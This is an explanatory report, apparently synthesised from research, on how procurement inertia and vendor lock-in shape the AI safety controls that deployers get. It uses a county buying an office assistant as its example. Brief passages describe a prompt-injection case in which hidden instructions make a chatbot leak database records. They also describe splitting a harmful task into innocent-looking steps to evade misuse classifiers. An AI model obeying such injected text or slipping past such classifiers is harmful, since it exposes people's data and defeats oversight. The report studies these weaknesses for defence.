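# How procurement inertia shapes which AI safety controls get deployed

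## What is an AI safety control, and at what point in a purchase is it chosen?

An AI safety control is any technical or organisational measure that makes harmful behaviour by an AI system in use less likely or less damaging. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out instructions for a weapon, a rule that a manager must approve each payment an AI agent proposes, and a log that investigators can later use to work out what the agent did.

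Most organisations buy their AI instead of building it. A deployer is an organisation that buys an AI system and uses it. An incumbent vendor is a supplier whose products the deployer already uses when it makes a new purchase. Procurement inertia is an organisation's tendency to keep buying from its current vendors, through its current procedures, when alternatives exist. It comes partly from switching costs, which are what a buyer must spend or lose to move to another vendor, including data conversion, retraining and new approvals. Lock-in occurs when these costs are so high that the buyer cannot credibly threaten to leave.

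Whether inertia leaves deployers with weaker safety controls than they could have had depends first on who runs each control and when in a purchase the buyer has any say over it.

### Who operates the controls

Three kinds of organization operate controls: the developer that trains the AI model, the platform that gives customers access to it, and the deployer. One company can be both developer and platform, as Google is with Gemini. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, covers many of the controls below and their weaknesses.

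| Operator | Control | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Safety training | People rate the model's answers and training rewards the better ones; developers also attack the model and train it to resist | Attackers keep finding new methods |
| Developer | Misuse classifiers | Programs watch for signs of malicious use, so that the developer can cut the user off | A user can split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps |
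| Developer | Usage policy | Terms forbid certain uses | Someone has to enforce it |
| Platform | Content filters | Programs check the prompt before the model receives it and the answer before the user does | Filters cost computing power, and some attacks get through |
| Platform | Identity and permissions | The assistant can open only what its user may open | Old permissions are often too generous |
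| Platform | Logs | The system records prompts, actions and overrides | A log that nobody reads prevents little |
| Deployer | Local evaluation | Staff test the system on the organisation's own data and users, before or during use | It takes time and skill |
| Deployer | Human approval | A person confirms an action before the system carries it out | People trust the system too much, or cannot keep up |
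| Deployer | Monitoring | Staff watch for abnormal behaviour and step in | It depends on the platform's logs |

No single control is reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers' success rate in tests of major models released up to August 2025 had been falling but was still fairly high. Well-designed systems therefore use several controls together, an approach engineers call defence-in-depth.

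The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, divides responsibility for one example failure among four parties. An attacker hides instructions in text that a customer-service chatbot reads (a "prompt injection"), and the chatbot gives away personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's vulnerability to prompt injection, and the cloud platform for keeping customers' systems separate. The application developer is responsible for the missing filters and access limits, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. Buying a better filter from a better vendor might have prevented the leak, as might leaving the database unconnected.

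Who operates a safety control depends on the type of product. When customers reach a model over the internet, the provider is responsible for its safety training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that when customers download the model's weights, this responsibility passes to the deployer, who can also train the safety away. For ready-made products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, CoSAI gives the customer no role in the model layer. The customer gets usage limits, sometimes a choice of model, and whatever configuration the application allows. Microsoft's customer guidance similarly assigns security duties to whoever performs the task and adds that a provider may choose to offer some controls as configuration options, so the vendor decides which controls the buyer can adjust.

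The EU AI Act divides responsibility in a similar way. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of a high-risk system must build human-oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The Commission's *Article 26* page says the deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend use when there is reason to suspect a risk. The logging duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so here too the deployer can do only what the product permits. These high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

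### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a county government with 5,000 office staff wants an AI assistant that drafts emails, summarises meetings and searches the county's documents. The county already rents its email, file storage and logins from one vendor, which sells such an assistant as an add-on.

IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* describes IEEE 3119, a standard for buying AI that has six processes: problem definition, solicitation preparation, vendor evaluation, solution evaluation, contract negotiation and contract monitoring. Configuration is not one of the six, although many controls take their final form during it. For the county, it makes more sense to follow the stages of need, market search, questionnaire, contract, configuration and renewal.

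The statement of need sets how much the assistant may do and what it may read. An assistant that only summarises can mislead staff or leak information, but one that sends emails and edits records can do damage by itself, so the county will want human approval and a way to halt it. CoSAI grades AI agents on six levels of autonomy, from supplying information only to making decisions across several domains, and shifts accountability from the user towards the supplier as autonomy rises. A reasonable requirement in the statement, such as "must work inside our present email", may also unintentionally limit the choice to one vendor.

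The county settles all of the developer's controls when it searches the market for a vendor. Safety training, misuse classifiers and usage policy come with the product, and the county cannot adjust them afterwards, so its only real choice is which vendor to use. A county that skips the search accepts the incumbent's version of all three without having seen another. Microsoft advises organisations to start with ready-made products like its Copilot line, for their first AI project and all later ones, saying this limits the expertise they need. The advice benefits Microsoft as the seller, but it may also be right for a county without AI engineers.

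The security questionnaire comes next. It changes no control directly, but it determines what the county knows about the product, and it can set a procurement floor, the minimum evidence or features a product must show before a buyer may purchase it. Buyers have many existing questions to draw on. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) had 243 control objectives, with separate guidance for model providers, application providers and customers, and a matching questionnaire for assessing vendors. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes a newer version with a separate section on model security.

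Governments that ask vendors about their AI systems often don't get full answers. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 forms that AI vendors had completed for American state and local governments, each with 23 open-ended questions. Twenty-one of the forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Some vendors could not answer because they had built on another company's model and could not see inside it.

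Not every product gets AI-specific questions. The American Civil Liberties Union, a large civil-rights organisation, uses its *Vendor Generative AI General Questionnaire* (2025) only for products whose generative AI features the buyer cannot switch off. Other products still get the ordinary security and privacy review. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but a feature that was off during the review can be turned on later.

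The contract determines what the county can find out about the system and whether it can leave the vendor. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends terms on testing information, known limitations, audit rights, changes to the model, notice of incidents, and transition help when the contract ends. Without such terms, vendors may promise very little. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane (2026) analysed the consumer terms of six generative AI services and found that all six disclaim any assurance of quality or appropriateness, even for paying customers. A county negotiates its own contract and may get better terms, but the consumer terms give some idea of where the bargaining starts.

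Most of the controls that the platform and the deployer operate are set during configuration, including which staff get the assistant, which folders it can search, whether it must ask before acting, and who receives the logs. *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026), a guide from GovRAMP, which lists authorised cloud products for its government members, tells buyers to ask which controls the provider runs and which the agency must configure. It recommends that AI features stay off until administrators have had training. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an office agent, Copilot Cowork, that combines user approvals with permission-based access. Permission-based access is only as tight as the customer's own permissions. If all 5,000 employees can open a forgotten folder of salary data, an assistant working for any of them probably can too. This is why the Cloud Security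 Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* tell auditors to check that a customer has its own configuration assessed and does not rely solely on its provider's audits.

By renewal, the product has changed since the county reviewed it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because models, surrounding software and user behaviour all change. At renewal, the county can reopen every earlier decision and leave if it dislikes what it finds. A county that is locked in can still review those decisions, but it lacks the leverage that comes from being able to leave.

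Often this sequence does not happen. GovRAMP notes that vendors frequently add AI to existing cloud products through routine updates. The county then first encounters the new assistant at the configuration step, and only if someone looks at the settings.

### Three ways inertia could weaken controls

Inertia could do harm in three ways. Buyers may choose the incumbent over a vendor with stronger controls (the selection effect). A vendor may invest less in safety once its customers cannot easily leave (the effort effect), which economists can model formally. Buyers may also keep the vendor's default settings, which differ between platforms, when the product allows stronger ones (the default effect).

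Some invented numbers help to keep them apart. Suppose 100 documents with hidden malicious instructions reach the county's assistant. The incumbent's product catches 70 of them on factory settings and 85 with every optional protection switched on. A rival's product, configured with equal care, catches 90. And the incumbent would have built a product that catches 92 if its customers had been freer to go. The default effect then costs the county 15 catches, the selection effect 5 and the effort effect 7. (The last two do not add up, since the county can only use one product.)

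Each effect needs a different remedy because the missing protection is in a different place. Against the selection effect, the county needs a real comparison before it signs, or a procurement floor that the weaker product fails. That does little about the effort effect when every vendor's customers are stuck, because the product that catches 92 does not exist. Vendors need a new incentive to build it, which could come from easier switching, legal liability, or a floor set higher than anything now on sale. To fix the default effect, somebody has to change the existing product's settings, or the vendor has to ship stricter ones. A reference architecture, a published design showing which components and settings a safe deployment should have and how they connect, could show the county which settings to change.

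The wrong remedy can make the problem worse. If the rival's product catches only 65 documents on factory settings, a county that never changes its settings would lose protection by switching.

Each route can also lead to better safety. An incumbent may have a larger security team than its rivals. It also already holds the customer's logins and permissions, while a rival has to rebuild those connections and may get them wrong. A vendor that expects to keep a customer for ten years might invest more in safety because it will still be there when something breaks. Default settings may be stricter than those a hurried administrator would choose.

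### What has to be true for the selection effect

The selection effect occurs only if buyers favour incumbents more than the product's merits justify and the incumbents' controls are weaker than those of a realistic alternative. If the incumbents' controls are not weaker, inertia leaves the buyer paying more or getting fewer features, but safety stays the same or even improves. If the controls are weaker but buyers judge products on their merits, they are already leaving the weaker product.

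Both must also hold in the same purchases. The average loss across all purchases is the share in which inertia changes the choice of vendor, multiplied by the average gap in controls within that share. If inertia changes the vendor in 30 of 100 purchases, and the products passed over in those 30 would have caught 10 percentage points more attacks, the average loss is 3 percentage points. A gap measured across the whole market could be badly misleading, because the buyers most attached to their current vendors may be the ones whose vendors are good.

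To count as realistic, the comparison product must be one the county could have bought at the time, at a price it could afford, and run with the staff it had. This excludes a research prototype with excellent filters, as well as a good product that needs twenty engineers to configure. The effort and default effects don't require a rival product. The effort effect compares the incumbent's product with what it would have been under more competition, and the default effect compares it with the same product under other settings.

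### What "weaker" can be measured by

Four measures come reasonably close to measuring safety itself. The detection rate is the share of attacks or harmful outputs that a control catches. It means little without the false-alarm rate, because a filter that blocks everything would have a perfect detection rate. Settings, such as whether an assistant asks before it sends an email, are easy to check. The share of a deployer's AI systems that have been evaluated locally shows how much of its AI anyone has tested under real conditions. Incidents are the closest measure of actual harm, but serious ones are rare, and an organisation with good logs will find more incidents than one with none.

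A certificate is a statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a published standard. CoSAI puts third-party attestations, such as SOC 2 reports on a supplier's security practices and ISO certificates, in a separate category from tests and operating logs. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies often rely on these documents as a rule of thumb, although no comparable scheme covers how a model behaves. Two vendors can hold the same certificate even if one's filter catches 70 attacks in 100 and the other's catches 90. A vendor can also practise proxy compliance, meeting the visible requirement exactly while doing less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

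Policy documents have a similar weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's framework, which lists "potential safeguards" for highly capable models in an appendix but does not commit the developer to any of them. The framework does require sufficient safeguards before release, but readers cannot tell from it which controls are running. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, observes that companies deploying AI offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, when they should be able to show a named reviewer with authority to intervene, a defined trigger for doing so, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

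The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about theirs. Comparisons between incumbent vendors and their rivals must therefore rely heavily on published settings and the vendors' own test results.

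## Why do organisations keep buying from the vendor they already have?

The selection effect occurs only if buyers favour their present vendor more than its product justifies. Economists have measured how strongly buyers favour their present vendor, but it is much harder to establish how much of that preference the product justifies.

### Federal mainframes in the 1970s

Greenstein (1993), in *Did Installed Base Given an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, measured the incumbent's advantage when US federal agencies bought mainframe computers. An agency was likely to buy again from the vendor whose machines it already had. Compatibility between the old and new machines separately influenced its choice of vendor.

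The working paper behind that article, Greenstein's *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement* (1990), gives the estimates in full. Greenstein inferred 2,282 purchases between 1972 and 1983 from year-to-year changes in each government office's equipment inventory. Among offices with machines from only one vendor, 84% of Honeywell's customers bought from Honeywell again, and 73% of Univac's customers bought from Univac again. IBM kept only 56%, although surveys of private companies in those years put its loyalty rate at about 90%.

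Raw loyalty rates mix the pull of the old vendor with the needs of the office, so Greenstein fitted a choice model to about 600 of the purchases, all from the five largest vendors. Each vendor j has a score u_j for a given office. The score depends on whether the vendor had already sold the office a system, how old that system was and how much the office had invested, and also on traits of the office, such as its military branch and the size of machine it wanted. The probability that the office chooses vendor j is then

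P(j) = exp(u_j) / [exp(u_1) + exp(u_2) + … + exp(u_5)]

If the five vendors were equally attractive apart from incumbency, each would win 20% of the time when there was no incumbent. With Greenstein's coefficients, an incumbent other than IBM wins about 73% of the time in an office whose newest machine is two and a half years old, the sample average. In the same situation, IBM wins about 67% of the time as the incumbent if the office has a machine from its 360 or 370 family, for which IBM sold compatible upgrades. If the office has only older IBM machines, IBM wins about 16% of the time, close to the 20% it would win with no incumbent.

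The older machines were mostly the 1400 series, which agencies had bought in the early 1960s. Moving from a 1400 to a 360 meant redesigning programs or running them through an inefficient emulator, so an office that had to do that work anyway had little reason to stay with IBM. Politics is a competing explanation, because Congressman Jack Brooks, whose committee oversaw federal computer purchases, had a reputation for holding up orders for IBM equipment. Greenstein thinks both factors probably played a part and that compatibility mattered more, since a general bias against IBM should have hurt it at offices with newer machines too.

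Whether an office already had a system from a vendor helped predict whether it would buy from that vendor again, but the amount it had invested predicted little once the model treated IBM separately. This fits one-time switching costs, such as setting up an operating system and training staff. But an office may also return to a vendor because the vendor suits it, and Greenstein acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish this from lock-in. This is a serious gap in the evidence for the selection effect, because a satisfied customer with a good product loses nothing by staying.

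Incumbency may also affect whether rivals get a chance to bid. *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding* (Greenstein, 1995) found that an agency's extensive experience with an incumbent helped predict whether it held a competition for its mainframe or bought directly from one supplier.

### Should a buyer count the cost of converting?

Conversion costs are the part of switching costs that comes from making old programs and data work on a new system. Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, showed that it can be a mistake for an agency comparing bids to add these costs to the rival's bid, even though the agency will have to pay them if it switches.

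Suppose the incumbent can supply a computer for $100,000, a rival can supply an equally good one for $110,000, and converting to the rival's system would cost $30,000. If the buyer adds the conversion cost to the rival's bid, the incumbent can charge almost $140,000 and still win. If the buyer has committed to ignoring that cost, the incumbent must charge less than $110,000. But if the vendors' costs are reversed, so that the incumbent's is higher, a buyer that counts conversion stays and pays about $130,000, while one that ignores it pays the rival about $110,000 plus $30,000 for conversion, a total of about $140,000.

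The better rule for a whole government therefore depends on how many of its offices are tied to the more expensive vendor. Call that share m. Rearranging Cabral and Greenstein's formulas, ignoring conversion costs is cheaper overall when

m < E(s) / [E(s) + K]

E(s) is the average conversion cost. K equals (1 − F)(c_h − c_l) + F·s_l, where c_h and c_l are the two vendors' production costs, F is the share of offices whose conversion cost is smaller than c_h − c_l, and s_l is the average conversion cost in those offices. In the paper's example, the production costs are 1.1 and 1, and conversion costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ignoring conversion costs is then better than counting them in full unless more than about 84% of offices are tied to the expensive vendor. If half the offices are tied to each vendor, the best policy is to count about a fifth of the conversion cost.

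Many US federal agencies believed that the General Services Administration (GSA), which supervised large computer purchases, gave conversion costs too little weight and forced them to switch vendors needlessly. Around 1980 the GSA began adding estimates of those costs to the bids of incompatible vendors. Government auditors had supported the change by showing that conversion costs were large. According to Cabral and Greenstein's analysis, large conversion costs alone did not justify the change.

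In their model, the competing machines work equally well, so it deals only with price. A county buying one AI assistant also bears the full cost of any unnecessary switch, while the federal government could offset that cost with lower bids on other purchases. Still, a buyer that adds every hour of retraining to a rival's price creates some of its own inertia, and its current vendor can charge more as a result.

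### Why agencies invite so few bidders

*Winning by Default* (Kang and Miller, 2021) reports that contracts with a single bid accounted for 44% of the US federal procurement budget in 2015. The paper examines information technology and telecommunications contracts from 2004 to 2015, most of them worth a few hundred thousand dollars. Its main sample has 6,981 contracts that agencies either negotiated after inviting competition or chose to award without it. Agencies invited competition for 34% of these, and the average contract drew 1.6 bids.

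Organisations may keep buying from the same vendor because looking for others costs more than it saves. Kang and Miller estimated a model in which an agency starts with one default seller, can pay to find others, and then bargains. Opening a contract to competition cost an estimated $60, which would include red tape and any favouritism towards the default seller. Finding each further seller cost about $1,700. The most an agency could gain by avoiding expensive sellers averaged $4,510, on contracts averaging $364,000. The gain was small because an estimated 94% of sellers were of the low-cost type and agencies could bargain the price down anyway. A rule making agencies search hard enough to attract two bids on average would have saved $950 per contract in payments but added about $1,340 in search costs.

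So an agency that takes the first acceptable seller may be spending public money well. But that depends on sellers being much alike. In the model, agencies would have sought about 6.5 bids if only half the sellers had been low-cost. Kang and Miller's sellers differ in cost, and AI vendors may differ far more in how well their safety controls work. Comparing controls also takes more work than collecting another quotation, because somebody has to test the products.

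The default seller in this model does not have to be an incumbent vendor. When agencies chose to skip competition in the wider set of contracts, 64% cited patents, copyright or a particular brand, and only 6% cited a follow-on contract. But a brand requirement can itself result from an earlier purchase. For example, an office whose documents are all in one vendor's format may have to ask for that vendor's software by name.

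### Routine, imitation and blame

High switching costs explain why some buyers stay with their current vendor, but others stay even when those costs are low. Sociology is more useful for explaining this second group.

Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) that society favours organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Both abilities depend on repeating the same routines, so organisations with stable routines tend to survive, and resistance to change comes with them. Hannan and Freeman judged inertia relative to the surroundings: an organisation is inert if it reorganises much more slowly than its environment changes. A county that takes a year to buy software was perhaps quick enough for payroll systems. It is very slow for AI models, which developers replace every few months. (Their theory mainly concerns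 an organisation's core, such as its goals and its basic technology. The choice of an email supplier is nearer the edge, where they expected change to be easier.)

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) argues that organisations that poorly understand a technology, or have unclear goals for it, tend to copy others in their field that look successful or legitimate, whether or not copying improves their results. A county's IT director may be unable to judge how well two AI assistants resist hidden malicious instructions, but can find out in an afternoon what the neighbouring counties bought. Copying favours the incumbent only while the neighbours use it too, and speeds up the switch once they start to leave.

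Fear of blame can also keep buyers with their current vendor. Kent Weaver, a political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about escaping blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Similarly, a purchasing officer who picks a new vendor has to explain that choice if the vendor's assistant leaks data, while a leak from the old vendor's assistant looks like bad luck. Which choice is safer depends on who is watching. In the federal offices that Greenstein studied, an IBM order was the one likely to attract trouble from Congress, despite the saying that nobody got fired for buying IBM.

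### The case for staying

A buyer can also have good reasons to stay. It has seen how its vendor handles an outage or a billing dispute, and the vendor has learned the buyer's particular needs. The buyer's staff know the menus, and its administrators know where the security settings are. Knowing the settings matters for safety because people misconfigure unfamiliar systems.

Existing approvals also save work, because a county's lawyers and security team have already reviewed the incumbent, at least for its older products. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026), a conceptual paper on how AI changes software purchasing, points out that vendors spread the cost of compliance across all their customers. Partly for this reason, the paper predicts that organisations will keep buying most regulated and mission-critical software, even though AI has made it cheaper to write their own.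 An established vendor with many regulated customers can spread compliance costs especially thinly.

A single supplier is also easier to hold responsible. If one company supplies the email, the logins and the assistant, fewer parties can blame each other when personal data leaks.

These are strong reasons for renewing an email contract but weaker ones for buying the same vendor's AI assistant, because years of reliable email are little evidence of how often an assistant obeys malicious instructions. The buyer also doesn't weigh the harm to others. If the assistant exposes residents' tax records, the residents suffer much of the harm, so a decision that is sensible for the county may still be bad overall. Staying can also make it harder to leave later. Klotz expects established vendors to raise switching costs by building AI into their customers' workflows and personalising it.

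### How strong is inertia in business AI?

Business buyers do not always buy from vendors that have supplied them before. Anthropic started in 2021 with no existing customers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of that year, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

Estimates of market share depend heavily on what they count. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates companies' spending on direct access to AI models through programming interfaces (APIs). *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026) reports that the polling firm Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 American decision-makers for the survey in September. Menlo has a financial interest in the result because it is an investor in Anthropic, which came first.

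Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, instead counts how many of its customers paid each AI company during a month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the October figures. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), but it leans towards technology companies and misses large enterprises that manage their spending elsewhere (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*). A third measure comes from the technology news site VentureBeat, to which 162 enterprises named the main platform on which they run AI agents (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

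| Source | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Share of API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Businesses that made a payment | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given |
| Marshall, August 2026 | Enterprises' main agent platform | 11% | 33% | 24% |

Anthropic's lead is largest in measures that give the most weight to heavy spenders. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and that engineering departments account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The dollar figures therefore mostly reflect spending by software engineers at technology and finance companies. These buyers can compare models themselves, and their choices are a poor guide to how a county government buys an office assistant.

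Menlo's breakdown of AI applications by type of work supports this reading. Companies built around AI have 96% of the coding market. Established software companies have 91% in IT, 88% in data science and 68% in human resources, and their shares in all three have grown since last year. An engineer can try a new coding tool and judge the results within a week, but an AI tool for HR needs access to personnel records, which are usually already in a vendor's system. The pattern is what Greenstein's compatibility result would predict, although Menlo's shares do not show how often the established company was already the buyer's vendor.

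Much of the newcomers' growth did not require customers to leave a vendor. Menlo found that 55% of the additional AI spending came from new budgets, not from existing software or labour budgets. Many companies also pay several AI vendors at once, and adding a second subscription is a much easier decision than cancelling the first. In Ramp's October data, 56.8% of businesses paid for some AI product. The shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to more than that, so at least 28.6% of all businesses, about half of those buying any AI, must have paid both.

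Changing the model inside an application that people already depend on usually takes extra engineering. In an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% of respondents said their company had made such a change in the past year. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 70% of those swaps took a few weeks or more of extra engineering and 36% took over a month. Only 13% were close to a simple change of settings. In 45% of cases the new model performed worse, and the company had to rework the application or return to the old model.

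The 47% is high by the standards of office software, but it can include upgrades between models from the same developer, so it is only an upper limit on changes of vendor. Engineers fit prompts, tools and tests to one model, and a new model may behave differently even if the same company made it. When an upgrade takes nearly as much work as a switch, the incumbent loses much of its advantage, as with the IBM 1400. PayPal told VentureBeat that it had cut back on fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a company's own examples, partly because it had to repeat the work for each new model. Doing less of it should also make PayPal's next change of vendor easier.

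### Newcomers sold through old contracts

A company can buy a newcomer's product through a vendor it already uses, without signing a contract with the newcomer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Anthropic's Claude models to its enterprise customers through a service called Bedrock (Fortune, 2026), and Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic. Google and Microsoft resell the models too. A company that already rents servers from AWS can add Claude to its existing bill, with the security review and payment terms already in place.

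About half of Anthropic's sales go through Amazon and Google. Their share of its revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which draws on Reuters' account of the company's share-offering documents. Anthropic paid the two clouds about 16 cents per dollar of these sales, and it told investors that their sales networks reach the clouds' existing customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts the share from cloud marketplaces at 48% for the first half of 2026. Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) gives total revenue for those six months as $16.3 billion, so about $7.8 billion came through the clouds. If the share held steady in the third quarter, they carried about $8 billion of that quarter's $17 billion.

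It is unknown how much of this money came through contracts that customers already had. Some customers may have opened a cloud account just to get Claude, but most probably did not, because the channel's main attraction is that it reaches existing customers. Still, roughly half of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who bought directly, which is strong evidence that many companies will take on a new supplier when they want its product enough. Anthropic also warned investors that most of its large customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

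When a company buys an AI model through its existing cloud provider, some controls come from the new vendor and others from the old one. An AWS customer that moves to Claude on AWS gets Anthropic's safety training, but Amazon still handles its logins, permissions and many of its logs. The company has chosen Amazon again for those controls, perhaps without considering another vendor.

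## How could dependence on a vendor weaken its safeguards?

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) formally models the effort effect, in which a vendor does less for safety because its customers cannot easily leave. The model has one vendor, one deployer, and a regulator that can penalise the vendor if there is evidence of harm.

### The model

The vendor chooses how far to let outsiders inspect the product through documents, logs and test access (auditability, t). It also chooses how much work to do to make harm less likely, such as training the model to resist malicious instructions (mitigation, e). The deployer then sees both choices, buys the product if t reaches the procurement floor, and decides how much monitoring, m, to do after buying.

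Two probabilities follow from these choices. The probability of harm is q = θ − e (never below zero), where θ is the risk without any mitigation. The probability that usable evidence comes to light is p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), where α and β measure how much auditability and monitoring help. Once the deployer has bought the product, the payoffs are

Vendor: B − k_t·t²/2 − k_e·e²/2 − λF·q·(p + Δ)

Deployer: V − I − k_m·m²/2 − κ·q·[1 − p·δ/(1 + s)]

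B is the sale's value to the vendor. The squared terms are the costs of auditability, mitigation and monitoring, and each extra unit costs more than the last. λF is the size of the penalty. Δ is the extra risk of a penalty created by independent auditors, who need neither the vendor's permission nor the deployer's help. V is the product's value to the deployer, I is the cost of integrating it, and κ is the cost of harm to the deployer.

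A deployer with evidence can recover part of its loss, for example by demanding compensation or threatening to leave. If switching were free, that part would be δ. A switching cost of s reduces it to δ/(1 + s), so the deployer recovers half as much at s = 1 and a tenth as much at s = 9.

The deployer keeps adding monitoring until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

k_m·m = κ·(θ − e)·β·exp(−αt − βm)·δ/(1 + s)

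The right-hand side shrinks as s grows. A county that cannot leave its vendor gains little from finding the assistant's mistakes, so it puts less effort into looking for them.

The vendor anticipates this. It sets auditability exactly at the floor, because it makes no sale below the floor, and above it the vendor would be paying to make its own failures easier to prove. Its best level of mitigation, up to a maximum of θ, is

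e = (λF/k_e)·(H + Δ), where H = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)/(1 + βm)

H is slightly larger than p because mitigation has a second benefit for the vendor. When the product is safer, the deployer monitors it less, so the remaining failures are less likely to be discovered.

Higher switching costs therefore reduce monitoring, which leaves less evidence and lowers expected penalties. The vendor then does less mitigation, and harm becomes more likely. Its documents stay at the floor throughout, so a buyer who read only those would notice no change. This is proxy compliance, which Burnat and Davidson measure against the mitigation that would be best for society, the smaller of 1/k_e and θ.

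### The worked example

Burnat and Davidson set θ at 0.6, the floor at 0.2, and every other parameter except s and Δ at 1. The best mitigation for society is then 0.6, which would remove the risk completely. The first three rows below are their results, and the fourth comes from solving the same equations with a floor of 0.4.

| Setting | s | Floor | Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
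| High lock-in | 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| High lock-in, higher floor | 9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

In this example, expected harm is about 0.21 when switching is free (s = 0) and rises to about 0.42 as switching becomes impossible. Lock-in can therefore double the harm, but some harm remains even with free switching because the vendor still escapes a penalty whenever nobody has evidence.

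Doubling the floor helps slightly more than cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1, assuming the extra documents are as useful to an investigator as the first ones, apart from ordinary diminishing returns. If a vendor can meet the higher floor by adding documents that help nobody detect a failure, expected harm stays at 0.37. If none of the required documents help (α = 0), expected harm is about 0.51 however high the floor is. The equations might roughly hold for a floor that requires activity logs and access for outside testers, but probably not for one that requires a statement of AI principles.

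The higher floor also makes selling more expensive, so the smallest benefit at which a sale is worthwhile for the vendor rises from about 0.12 to 0.23. A large incumbent can absorb the added cost more easily than a small rival with few customers, so a floor meant to raise safety could also leave buyers with fewer vendors.

### Four ways to raise the vendor's effort

Burnat and Davidson examine four levers: independent audit, portability, incident reporting and liability. Independent audit raises Δ, and in the example a Δ of about 0.42 is enough for the vendor to remove all the risk at any switching cost. The easier switching in the table's third row therefore reduces the risk no further. An audit that the vendor controls adds little to Δ, because the auditors may never see the worst failures.

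Portability means making it easier to take data and settings to another vendor, which lowers s. In the model, it works only by encouraging the deployer to monitor. Burnat and Davidson expect it to help most where the deployer has much to lose and knows how to monitor, so it might help a large bank a lot but do little for a small county with nobody to read the logs. Portability benefits society only if the extra mitigation is worth more than the cost of the extra monitoring.

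Under mandatory incident reporting, each unit of risk adds μρ to the vendor's expected penalty, where μ is the size of the sanction and ρ is the probability that an incident reaches the regulator in a usable form. Even if the law requires reports of every serious incident, ρ can be close to zero if deployers do not notice incidents or nobody follows up the reports.

Liability makes the vendor pay for harm directly, whether or not its own records reveal the failure. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* compares how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In America, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless until fraud became epidemic. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

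AI vendors can often avoid liability by contract. Hua and Spier (2020), in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, modelled a firm whose heaviest users benefit most from its product but also have the most accidents. If those users' benefits grow faster than their losses, the firm disclaims liability and invests too little in safety. An AI office assistant may well fit this model, since the staff who use it most give it the most chances to leak something. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and offers some protection, but Burnat and Davidson note that claimants must still prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between the two. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

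Burnat and Davidson call audit rights the strongest single lever, but in their equations audit has no more effect than reporting or liability. With the example's numbers, 0.42 of any one of them reduces harm to zero. Which one works best depends on factors outside the model, such as whether auditors get real access and whether a court can establish what an AI system did.

### What the model leaves out

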